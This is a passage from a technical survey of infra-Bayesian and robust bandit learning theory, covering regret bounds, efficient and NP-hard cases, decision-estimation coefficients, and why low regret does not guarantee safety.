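They also explain why running averages work less well once there are states. Suppose every episode passes through a second-step state whose loss is 0 for the first 990,000 episodes and 1 for the last 10,000. The running average for that state never exceeds 0.01, so the first-step learner receives estimates that add up to at most 100, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. In a bandit, an arm's earlier low losses offset its later high ones, but here the outdated average also misleads the learner about a different decision, the one at the first step. Liu and colleagues prove that one earlier algorithm of this type has regret of order K^(2/3) in some two-step games.

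Their own algorithm keeps a weight for each of up to (HK + 1)^S tables of predicted future losses. With 10 steps, 50 states and a million episodes, that limit is about 10³⁵⁰, so the result concerns the amount of data needed, not computation. The result is also much weaker than the infra-POMDP theorem because it assumes that the learner sees the state, the game restarts after every episode, and the opponent fixes its rule for each state when an episode begins.

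Their benchmark is stricter than the maximin value because it takes the worst case over only the policies the opponent used. If A's loss rate is 0.3 in every episode and B's is 0.5, this benchmark is 0.3, and always playing B has a regret of 0.2 per episode. If the opponent raises A's rate to 0.6 even once, the benchmark returns to 0.5.

### Why a law can't mention the discount factor

Learnability is defined by fixing a law and then letting γ tend to 1. If the law could change with γ, the agent might never become patient enough to test it.

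Suppose a familiar lever pays 0.3 per pull. A new lever either never pays or pays nothing for its first n pulls and then 1 per pull forever. For a fixed n, trying the new lever n times loses at most 0.3(1 − γⁿ), which tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so the pair is learnable. If n is instead 0.5/(1 − γ), the test takes up about 39% of the total discount weight even as γ approaches 1. An agent that skips the test has a regret of about 0.31 if the lever would eventually have paid, while an agent that carries it out has a regret of about 0.12 if the lever never pays. The agent can't tell the two cases apart until the test is over, so no family of policies learns both.

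This restriction rules out laws such as "the total discounted loss from everything else in the world is at most 0.4". *Performance guarantees* considers such laws as a way to describe a world that is only partly understood but not as bad as possible. One alternative is a law about a fixed window, such as "at least 40 heads in every 100 flips". But if heads and tails come in doubling runs (one head, two tails, four heads and so on), every law of this form is eventually false. A law about the long-run average guarantees nothing. Any finite record can continue in a way that gives the required average, so the closed credal set contains every sequence.

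A running total is another way to express an average in this example, although according to the post there doesn't seem to be one. In the doubling runs, at every point, at least a third of the flips so far are heads. This condition is closed and doesn't depend on γ. If each head gives a reward of 1, summation by parts shows that the condition guarantees a normalised reward of at least 1/3 at every γ. However, checking it requires an unbounded counter, so the theorem about finite-state infra-POMDPs doesn't apply.

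### Disputes over the definition

Bayesian infra-regret combines probabilities over laws, a worst case within each law, and probabilities within each environment. A reader found this odd and also asked how someone can assign probabilities to the members of a hypothesis class while admitting that the truth lies outside it. Kosoy pointed to uniform bounds and added that the class probably contains a non-trivial law that describes the truth coarsely. On this view, Bayesian infra-regret is the difference between the agent's performance and that of a policy that knows which law holds.

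This answers the objection if the prior weights express how much the designer cares about regret under each law. The weights are harder to interpret as ordinary probabilities, because several laws can be true at once, as with the two ranges for arm A.

Pathak suggested using a credal set in a different place. The proposal keeps classical regret for each environment, averages it over a distribution on environments, and takes the worst case over a credal set of such distributions. This gives worst-case regret when the credal set contains every distribution and Bayesian regret when it contains only one.

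Kosoy objected that this doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. The AXRP interview's example of a bit sequence in which every second bit is zero and the others can be anything shows the problem. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct guess, and the credal set includes the distribution in which fair coin flips determine the free bits. The classical benchmark is a policy that guesses every bit correctly, but any agent guesses half of the free bits wrong on average. Regret under Pathak's definition therefore stays at about 1/4 or more, however patient the agent is. Under the infra-Bayesian definition, an agent that learns to guess zero for every second bit and tosses a coin for the others has vanishing regret.

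### The 2026 implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues released a proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for problems without states. As a first check, they gave it a single hypothesis containing only ordinary probabilities. In four two-armed bandit problems, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior.

Aryal and colleagues test unquantifiable uncertainty with two arms. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent knows these ranges and always pulls the second arm. Its ordinary regret can reach 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for always pulling the first arm. Each Bayesian baseline is certain that the true probabilities lie at one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, and that the task isn't meant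 to show learning.

They say the agent is correct to keep pulling the second arm even if the first repeatedly pays more, since an adversary might be setting a trap. In a long game, however, the agent can be cautious without doing this. The policy with the lowest average loss would switch to the first arm and still have vanishing infra-regret.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave another $1 behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the test required no learning.

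The "trap bandit" comes closest to a test of learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to whether the world is risky. The baselines are Bayesian agents that either take the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or use posterior sampling.

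| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | posterior sampling, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | greedy, prior 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | posterior sampling, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
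| 1% | greedy, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | posterior sampling, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior. Compared with the greedy agent with a correct prior, it does equally well when most worlds are risky and much worse when most are safe. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. With these values, a greedy Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave more reward would avoid the trapped arm whenever it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage therefore depends on the Bayesian agents having a very optimistic prior.

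These experiments hardly test the learnability theory, because the table measures regret against the best policy for the actual world, not against the maximin value. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent has regret of about 0.4 per pull because it almost always chooses the worse arm, yet that arm's payout of 0.3 is the most the agent can guarantee if the world might be risky. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret bounds remain linear. A test of learnability would measure the shortfall from the maximin value over longer and longer games, against adversaries that adapt to the agent, and check whether the shortfall per round tends to zero.

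## Regret rates for robust bandits

When there are infinitely many arms, the infra-regret bounds for UCB1 and Exp3 are useless, and the learner has to exploit what the arms have in common. In Kosoy's traffic example, every arm obeys the same equations, even though two nearly identical arms may have very different rewards.

### Traffic lights as a robust bandit

In Kosoy's three-road city, the road for through traffic crosses both the beach road and the cinema road. An arm sets four durations, one for red and one for green at each crossing. The outcome is the day's traffic on the three roads, and the reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time. The probability that a driver meets a red light equals the share of time it is red, and a driver who meets one waits half the red phase on average. If the beach road has 30 seconds of red and 60 of green, beachgoers wait 5 seconds on average at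 the crossing and through traffic waits 20.

Suppose the true law, which the learner doesn't know, fixes the expected leisure traffic at 0.6 units a day and the expected through traffic at 0.4. The adversary chooses how the leisure traffic splits. If the lights at the cinema crossing have the opposite timing to those at the beach crossing, the worst case is that all the leisure traffic goes to the cinema, and the total wait is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 25 = 22. Setting every phase to 45 seconds gives a better guarantee, because the total wait is then 0.6 × 11.25 + 0.4 × 22.5 = 15.75 however the leisure traffic splits.

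Because the split can vary, the arms don't have the fixed mean rewards that a stochastic bandit requires. Adversarial bandit algorithms can handle infinitely many arms only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way, such as linearly. Drivers might abruptly change their plans when a red light exceeds a minute, so a tiny change in the arm could change the reward a lot. But the set of possible responses stays regular, because the same two totals constrain the traffic under every setting.

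### Kosoy's assumptions and bound

Kosoy makes four assumptions:

- A law restricts only the expected outcome of each arm.
- The restriction consists of linear equations.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a bounded rate.
- A finite list of unknown parameters enters the equations linearly, and every arm has at least one allowed expected outcome.

The second assumption rules out some simple laws. If the learner sees only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward or doesn't constrain it, so a law that puts the expected reward between 0.3 and 0.45 doesn't qualify. Kosoy reports that laws made of such inequalities often have poor regret bounds. This is why the learner in the traffic example observes the traffic and not just the waiting time.

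The regret bound also depends on the angle at which the equations cut the set of possible outcomes. For a point that satisfies the equations but lies outside this set, we can divide its distance from the set by its distance from the outcomes in the set that satisfy the equations. Kosoy calls the smallest such ratio, over all such points, the sine, S.

For example, let the outcomes fill a disc of radius 1, and let the law confine the expected outcome to a horizontal line at height h. Then S = √(1 − h²), which is 1 for a line through the centre, 0.14 at height 0.99, and 0 for a tangent. Moving the line from 0.99 to 1 shrinks the allowed outcomes from a segment of length 0.28 to a single point, so a learner that knows the height to within 0.01 may be wrong about the worst outcome by 0.14. This problem doesn't arise in the traffic example, where S is at least 0.71 in Euclidean distance.

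Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a confidence set of laws. It picks the law in this set with the highest maximin value and plays that law's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to make the set much thinner in some direction. Then it discards the laws that don't fit and repeats. Each cut removes at least a constant fraction of the set's volume, so there can't be many cuts before the remaining uncertainty hardly matters. The infra-regret after T rounds is at most of order

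R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T / S, up to logarithms and a smaller term.

Here Z is the dimension of the parameter space, W is the number of equations, and R measures how well conditioned the equations are. The number of arms doesn't appear. Kosoy's thesis shows that no power-law bound can omit S or R. It also proves a bound that grows only as ln T for classes with a positive gap. The natural way to guarantee such a gap is demanding, since it requires the best arm's *worst* expected reward to exceed every inferior arm's *best* expected reward by a fixed amount.

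The bound can be very large. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts drug doses every month for a patient with three symptoms, one of them unpredictable. In this example, Z = 10, W = 5, S = 1 and R is at most 12, so the factor in front of √T is about 4,600 even without constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 21 million months. For ordinary linear bandits, the bound grows like Z², whereas the best possible rate grows like Z.

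### The ellipsoid learner

Kosoy's analysis does not determine how long IUCB takes to compute its choices. Kosoy and Pathak begin with a learner that has a worse regret rate but runs in polynomial time. The set of arms x and the set of outcomes y are each a ball of radius 1, and the reward is a·x + b·y. A law requires the expected outcome m of arm x to satisfy Cm + Bx + d = 0, where C, B and d are unknown. Equivalently, the vector w = (1, x, m) must lie in a linear subspace L, which is the same for every arm.

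The learner summarises its observations with an ellipsoid E, the set of vectors w with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1. The matrix V starts as the identity divided by n, so E starts as a ball of radius 1/√n. The learner plays in blocks of n rounds, keeping the same arm within each block.

1. For each arm x, its guessed means are the outcomes m for which (1, x, m) lies in E. If some arm has no guessed mean, the learner plays such an arm.
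2. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst guessed mean gives the highest reward.
3. At the end of the block it computes the average outcome ȳ. If w = (1, x, ȳ) lies outside E, it adds wwᵀ to V, which enlarges E to include w.

Suppose arms and outcomes are numbers between −1 and 1, the reward is the outcome, and under the true law arm x has expected outcome 0.5x. With n = 10,000, E starts with radius 0.01 and no arm has a guessed mean. The learner plays, say, x = 1 and sees an average of about 0.5. E is now long and thin and passes through (1, 1, 0.5), so x = −1 still has no guessed mean. The learner plays that arm and sees an average of about −0.5. After these two blocks, E contains a point close to (1, x, 0.5x) for every arm x, so the learner has a guessed mean for each of the infinitely many arms.

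If the law leaves part of the outcome free, E covers only what the adversary has done so far. The worst guess may then be too optimistic, but the learner doesn't need to know about options the adversary never uses. When the adversary does something new, the learner may lose a lot of reward for one block, and E grows.

Three lemmas limit the total loss:

- With high probability, every point of E lies within about 1/√n of L.
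- If w = (1, x, y) is at distance s from L, the reward r(x, y) is at most Gs below the reward that arm x guarantees, where G = √3(1 + 1/S)‖b‖.
- The learner enlarges E at most about log n times.

The first lemma follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, by which the block average is close to the average of the adversary's expected outcomes. That average satisfies the equations because they are linear. The second lemma uses the sine condition. The third holds because each enlargement at least doubles the determinant of V, which can't exceed a power of n.

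Let V* be the maximin value of the true law. In a block that leaves E unchanged, the average outcome is one of the guessed means, so the average reward is at least the worst guess for the arm played. The learner chose the arm with the highest worst guess, so that guess is at least as high as the worst guess for the truly best arm. By the first two lemmas, the latter is at least V* minus a term of order 1/√n. The block's regret is therefore at most of order √n. There are at most T/n such blocks, so their total regret is at most of order T/√n.

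A block that enlarges E can have regret of order n, but there are only about log n of these. Up to logarithms, the total is

n + T/√n.

Setting n = T^(2/3) makes both terms T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the blocks have 10,000 rounds each and both terms are 10,000.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

Fixed blocks waste rounds, because the learner has to finish a block even when the first few outcomes are clearly new. Kosoy and Pathak's better learner measures novelty by the penalty p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, with V starting at the identity. It plays the arm with the highest value of

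min over y of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)].

The algorithm ends a block once n × p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is the number of rounds in the block, so a large surprise can end it almost immediately. The algorithm then adds n × wwᵀ to V.

With high probability, the reward that arm x guarantees is at most r(x, y) + c√p(x, y) for every y, where c grows only logarithmically with T. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives c√p ≤ λp + c²/(4λ). So for the arm the learner chooses,

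V* − r(x, ȳ) ≤ λ p(x, ȳ) + c²/(4λ).

The stopping rule keeps n × p at 4 or less, so multiplying by n bounds the block's regret by 4λ + nc²/(4λ). There are about log T blocks and their lengths add up to T, so total regret is of order λ log T + T/λ. Choosing λ = √T makes this √T up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which worked from their accumulated notes.

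Constants can delay the benefit of the better rate. In the one-dimensional example above, the T^(2/3) bound first falls below the largest possible regret at about 220 million rounds, while the √T bound with λ = √T does so only at about 13 billion. Setting λ to about 20√T balances the two terms in the √T bound and lowers the 13 billion to about 40 million. But finding the best λ requires knowing S, which the published choice of λ = √T does not.

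To choose an arm, the learner solves a maximisation with a minimisation inside it. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints. This problem isn't concave, but Bienstock proved that those with a fixed number of such constraints can be solved to any accuracy in polynomial time. An error of 1/T per choice adds at most 1 to the total regret. The running time and regret are polynomial in the dimensions, the reward range and 1/S, so the guarantee weakens for nearly tangent laws.

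No learner can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors, because robust bandits include ordinary linear bandits, where arm x has expected reward θ·x for an unknown θ. To write a linear bandit as a robust bandit, let the outcome be the reward, and let the law require its mean to be θ·x. The adversary may then draw independent rewards exactly as the linear bandit would, and the maximin value equals the best arm's mean. A robust learner with regret below order √T would therefore contradict the known lower bound for linear bandits.

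### Where efficient learning stops

Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard under any of three small changes to these assumptions: the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, the arms fill a general polytope, or the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm. An efficient randomised learner for any of these cases would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

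In each case, it is hard even to plan, that is, to find the best arm for a *known* law. Any good learner can be used to plan by simulating it against an adversary that always picks the worst outcome the known law allows. If the learner's average regret is small enough, the arm it plays in a randomly chosen round is nearly optimal with probability at least 2/3.

The polytope proof encodes MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. An arm gives each point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. For each edge, the law forces one coordinate of the outcome to equal a small multiple of xᵢ − xⱼ. The reward is one further coordinate, which the adversary makes as negative as the ball allows. The larger the forced coordinates are, the less negative the adversary can make the reward, so the best arm maximises Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)². This sum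 is largest when every xᵢ is 1 or −1, and it then equals four times the number of edges between the two groups.

If the arms form a simplex, the problem is easy again because the learner can run Exp3 on the corners alone. An n-dimensional simplex has n + 1 corners, compared with 2ⁿ for a cube.

Some natural problems are hard cases, including those with finitely many possible observations, where the expected outcome is a list of probabilities and these lists form a simplex. The traffic lights don't meet the conditions either, since their arms and outcomes fill boxes and the reward isn't linear in the durations. With only four durations, a computer could search a fine grid, but this becomes infeasible for a large city. Kosoy's statistical bound still applies to such problems, so the obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of data.

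Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a class in which each law specifies k points in a graph and requires that all of them be joined to one another. Each arm is also a set of k points, and its reward is the share of pairs among them that are joined. Given the law, the best arm is the set it specifies. But the adversary can show the same graph in every round, and then any set of k mutually joined points in that graph could be the one the true law specifies. To get low regret, the learner has to find such a set, which is NP-hard.

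### A decision-estimation coefficient for laws

Appel and Kosoy look for regret bounds that apply to any class of laws, without considering computational efficiency. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which measures how much regret a learner must incur while its data can't distinguish the truth from its estimate.

The first change is to the distance between hypotheses. Suppose the learner estimates that a lever pays with probability 0.5, and a law says the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6. Data that match the estimate could never refute this law, so the distance from the estimate to the law should be zero. For two credal sets, Appel and Kosoy define

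D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

where D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance. It is zero exactly when Φ contains Ψ. In the example, the squared distance is 0 from the estimate to the law but 0.021 from the law to the estimate. (Appel and Kosoy halve the squared Hellinger distance.)

The second change makes the regret term the law's maximin value minus the reward that the *estimate* predicts for the learner's action. The third change softens the limit on distance. The constrained DEC excludes every law whose squared distance from the estimate exceeds ε², and Appel and Kosoy couldn't show any regret guarantee for those laws. Their "fuzzy DEC" lets the opponent assign weights to laws, with total weight at most 1 and weighted squared distance at most ε². A law at squared distance 2ε² can have weight 1/2, so half of its regret counts. Unlike the constrained version, the fuzzy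 DEC can be computed exactly from the offset version, by adding γε² to the offset value (or to zero, if that value is negative) and minimizing over γ.

Their version of Estimation-to-Decisions minimises the fuzzy DEC in each round and discards laws whose accumulated distance from the estimates is too large. Its estimator must meet two requirements.

- **Low inaccuracy:** the squared distances from the estimates to the true law must have a small sum, β.
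- **Low optimism:** the total reward that the estimates predict may exceed the total expected reward by at most a small amount, α.

For robust bandits, unlike in the classical theory, accuracy does not imply low optimism, as a toy example from Appel and Kosoy shows. Suppose that under a true law an arm's reward is at least 0.7, its actual reward is 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, so its inaccuracy is zero, but the prediction overstates the reward by 0.1 in every round.

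If both limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ, infra-regret over T rounds is at most

2T × (fuzzy DEC at ε = √(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

The DEC term accounts for the gap between the maximin value and the predicted reward, and α accounts for the gap between the predicted and expected rewards.

### Estimating with a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy build an estimator that works like a prediction market, partly inspired by work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Each law has a bettor with some starting wealth, and the market's odds are the estimate. A bettor bets only if the odds fall outside what its law allows.

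Suppose the market assigns probability 0.5 to a coin landing heads, and a law requires that probability to be at least 0.6. The law's bettor multiplies its wealth by 1.1005 if the coin lands heads and by 0.8995 if it lands tails, which is a fair bet at the market's odds. The bettor's expected wealth grows by 2% per round if the true probability of heads is 0.6, and by 8% if it is 0.9.

The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep making a profit, because it would eventually own more than the total. The market's predictions therefore can't keep contradicting a true law. A "pessimistic" bettor, which profits when rewards fall short of the market's prediction, limits optimism in the same way.

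For 1,000 laws, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the theorem gives β = ln(2 × 1,000/0.01) ≈ 12.2 and α ≈ 470. The number of laws affects only β, and only logarithmically, much as in Bayesian updating. Appel and Kosoy handle infinite classes by covering them with finitely many slightly enlarged laws and running the market on those.

For the linear classes that Kosoy studied, the fuzzy DEC is at most of order (1/S + 1)R√(WZ) × ε, and β is of order Z, up to logarithms. Substituting ε = √(Z/T) gives

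(1/S + 1) × R × Z × √(WT).

The bound's factor of Z is the product of two factors of √Z, one from the DEC and one from estimation. The old bound had Z² instead. When Z = 10, this change alone makes the bound ten times smaller, so it becomes useful after a hundredth as many rounds. The proof covers finite sets of arms and outcomes, but their sizes don't appear in the rate.

### Robust MDPs and the cost of hindsight

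A robust MDP assigns each state and action a credal set for the reward and next state. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions (S no longer means the sine), Appel and Kosoy prove an infra-regret bound of

H√(S³AT), up to logarithms.

In Appel and Kosoy's terms, the DEC contributes √(HSA) and the estimator contributes √(HS²). *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* gave the earlier bound, H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Part of the difference arises because Appel and Kosoy essentially assume that an episode's total reward is at most 1, which removes one factor of H. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. The older algorithm is also computationally efficient, unlike the new one.

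Liu and colleagues describe their √T result as the first for games with an unobserved opponent. This doesn't contradict Appel and Kosoy, because the players in a Markov game move simultaneously, whereas nature in a robust MDP sees the agent's action before choosing. If an agent wins when it picks the same side of a coin as its opponent, it can win half the time in a Markov game by picking at random. In the corresponding robust MDP, it can't guarantee any wins, because nature can always pick the other side. Both papers leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach √T.

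These results use the value of the game as their benchmark, as *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) did for opponents whose actions the learner can see. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* uses a game that works like a combination lock to prove that competing with the best policy in hindsight is exponentially hard.

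At each step there are two states, labelled 0 and 1, one of which is on the path to the reward. The opponent chooses at random in every episode which label that is. The action that keeps the agent on the path depends on the label and on one bit of a secret code, which never changes. An agent that has made a mistake sees the same random labels as one that hasn't, so it learns nothing until the end of the episode. Each episode therefore tests just one of 2^H codes, and over K episodes hindsight regret is at least of order

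min(√(2^H × K), K).

With 30 steps, regret against the best policy in hindsight stays linear for about a billion episodes, because that policy uses the code and gets the reward every time. Regret against the value of the game is negligible, because the opponent could have changed the code in every episode, and then no policy would do better than guessing.

### What the general bounds determine

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has worst-case regret of order T^p for some p below 1. This is stricter than the definition used for laws so far, which lets the speed of learning differ between hypotheses and sets no minimum. The fuzzy DEC nearly determines which classes meet the stricter definition. A class is learnable if its fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and an estimator with sublinear β and α exists. It isn't learnable if the fuzzy DEC shrinks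 more slowly than every positive power of ε.

The bounds are much less precise about the rate itself. Ignoring estimation error and logarithms, they give:

| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The lower bound doesn't apply in the first row, which includes linear robust bandits. Their matching √T lower bound comes from ordinary linear bandits. The general theory also gives no efficient algorithm, since its algorithm has to track every law in the class and solve a game over all of them in each round.

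Most of the tools in these proofs come from the classical theory.

| Result | Tools |
|---|---|
| Kosoy's √T bound | optimism, Azuma–Hoeffding, volume of a confidence set |
| Kosoy and Pathak's T^(2/3) and √T bounds | optimism, Azuma–Hoeffding with a union bound, determinant argument from linear bandits |
| Polynomial running time | convex duality, Sion's minimax theorem, Bienstock's theorem |
| √T lower bound | known lower bound for linear bandits |
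| NP-hardness | Markov's inequality, reductions from MAX-CUT and clique problems |
| Appel and Kosoy's upper bounds | Estimation-to-Decisions, Hellinger distance, betting argument, covering numbers |

Kosoy's volume argument also relies on John's ellipsoid theorem, a result from convex geometry that bandit courses don't always cover. The ellipsoid learner's regret proof doesn't use this theorem, and a reader who can follow the analysis of linear bandits can check that proof line by line.

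## Why a regret bound is not a safety guarantee

Someone who has verified a regret theorem may be tempted to argue as follows. The agent has low regret, so it does nearly as well as the best policy. The best policy doesn't cause disasters, so the agent is safe. This argument needs several premises that the theorem doesn't supply:

- low total regret leaves no room for a disaster;
- low expected regret makes terrible runs too rare to matter;
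- the real environment belongs to the hypothesis class;
- the stated reward covers everything the designer cares about;
- the agent can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning.

### A thousand units of loss

A regret of √T over a million rounds is 1,000 units. That is negligible if each unit is a coin, but if each unit is a patient who would have lived under the better treatment, an algorithm can meet the bound and still leave 1,000 patients dead.

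Rescaling the losses doesn't help. Most bounds assume losses between 0 and 1, so if a catastrophe is a million times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the catastrophe can have a loss of 1 and the mistake a loss of 0.000001. The bound still permits a regret of 1,000, which is now enough for a thousand catastrophes. A catastrophe that outweighs *any* number of ordinary mistakes can't be represented on this scale unless ordinary mistakes have a loss of 0.

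In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round is then the product of the payoffs. Suppose an agent runs a 1% risk in each of T = 10,000 rounds, while the best policy runs none. The agent's regret in summed payoffs is 100, or √T, but its probability of survival is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for "subconstant" regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret per round, tends to zero as the horizon grows.

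### Rare runs with very high regret

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound. These include posterior sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB with confidence intervals based on KL divergences. For normal rewards and many other continuous ones, Fan and Glynn prove that the probability of regret above x is 1/x, up to constant and logarithmic factors, for x from a small power of T to a constant fraction of T. Over a million rounds, the probability of losing a constant fraction of the available reward is on the order of one in a million. Such runs add only about one unit to the expected regret, so the expectation barely reflects them.

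The usual cause is an unlucky start for the best arm. Take two arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and means μ₁ > μ₂, and suppose the best arm's early rewards look as if its mean were some much lower number m. An optimised policy gives up on that arm after about 2 ln(T)/(μ₂ − m)² pulls. Each pull that looks like this multiplies the probability of the run by about exp(−(μ₁ − m)²/2), so the whole unlucky start has a probability of about

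T^(−r), where r = ((μ₁ − m)/(μ₂ − m))².

As m falls, r approaches 1. The policy then hardly returns to the best arm for the rest of the game.

Regret has a somewhat lighter tail when each arm pays either 0 or 1. For two arms with payout probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives an exponent of ln(0.4)/ln(0.5) ≈ 1.32, so the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly x^(−1.32). Wrong assumptions about the noise are more harmful. If KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with a certain variance and the best arm's true variance is larger, even the expected regret can grow like a power of T, and that power approaches 1 as the true variance increases.

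More exploration makes the regret tail lighter. Doubling it changes the tail from 1/x to about 1/x², but also roughly doubles the expected regret. UCB1's wide confidence radius therefore makes very large regret less likely, even though it raises expected regret above the Lai–Robbins bound. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) continues work on this subject.

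### Failing on a sequence outside the class

A policy can learn a whole class of environments and still behave absurdly in a simple environment outside it. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the class contains every bandit with observations 0 and 1. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X. The policy in the example instead plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and switches permanently to X at the first deviation.

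Suppose Y produces a 0 with probability q. The policy plays Y in the first round for certain, in the second with probability q, in the third with probability q(1 − q), and so on. The expected number of times it plays Y is

(1 + q)/(1 − q(1 − q)),

which is 2 for a fair coin and never more than 2.16. (The post treats the fair coin as the worst case, but the maximum is at q ≈ 0.73.) Normalised regret is therefore at most 2.16(1 − γ) on every bandit, and the policy learns the class. If the observations really do alternate, however, it plays Y forever and its normalised regret is 1. Adding a little noise to the alternation doesn't rescue the agent, because a similar policy can tolerate some deviations and still have low regret on every bandit.

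A policy that learns a richer class can still fail, but on different sequences. Finite-state communicating POMDPs include a machine that alternates, so a policy that learns this class can't fail on the alternating sequence. It can still fail on the sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any larger square) and a 0 elsewhere. Every POMDP in the class assigns extremely low probability to a long stretch of this sequence, but the pattern is simple enough that a real process might produce it.

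Laws fix part of this problem. Suppose the agent also loses 10 for every 1 it observes, and a law forces a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 but leaves the other bits open. An adversary can then put a 1 at no more than two thirds of the positions, so always playing X guarantees a long-run loss of at most 6.67 per round. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so a policy that plays Y throughout the square-free sequence loses 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per round. The law allows that sequence, so the policy has an infra-regret of at least 0.41 per round and doesn't learn any class that contains the law.

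A law that covers only the multiples of 4 is too weak to exclude the failure. The adversary can then force a loss of 7.5 per round, which is more than 7.08, so the failure doesn't make the policy's worst case any worse. A law excludes such a failure only if the gap between the law's worst-case loss and the actual loss is smaller than the loss the failure adds.

### The hot stove

The post raises an objection based on this gap. In its example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, and none of its laws explains this luck. The agent would now do better than the maximin value even if it burnt its hand, so the regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

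Kosoy replied in the comments that touching the stove is exploration, which every learner needs, and that early chemists' experiments may have looked just as foolish. David Matolcsi, who wrote the post, answered that the agent in the story has already explored the stove many times. He found it odd that a change in the weather could remove a guarantee about stoves.

Kosoy conceded that the bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms with such bounds would behave better. An algorithm like UCB picks a hypothesis that is plausible given past observations and follows the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. It touches the stove only if doing so is worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

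This defence depends on the algorithm rather than the bound, and it also requires the optimal policy to be sensible. Suppose observation p has a loss of 0 and q has a loss of 1, while action a has a loss of 0 and b has a loss of 0.1. If a patient agent knows nothing about the environment, "play a, except play b after seeing p" is optimal, because p never occurs in the worst case. Kosoy suggested requiring the agent to converge to a "robustly optimal" policy for the true law, which is a limit of policies that are optimal for that law with a little noise added.

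Kosoy then withdrew the requirement, because two laws can be true at once, one tighter than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, since there is always some hypothesis left under which touching it helps. The exchange produced no criterion that rules out this behavior.

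### The wrong reward, and traps

Regret measures performance only on the stated reward. Suppose two levers give a reward with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, and each pull of the second lever also injures a bystander, which the reward does not count. By the earlier analysis, UCB1 pulls the harmless lever at most about 2,310 times on average in 100,000 rounds. It therefore causes at least 97,600 injuries on average, compared with 50,000 for a player who picks at random. A tighter regret bound would raise this minimum.

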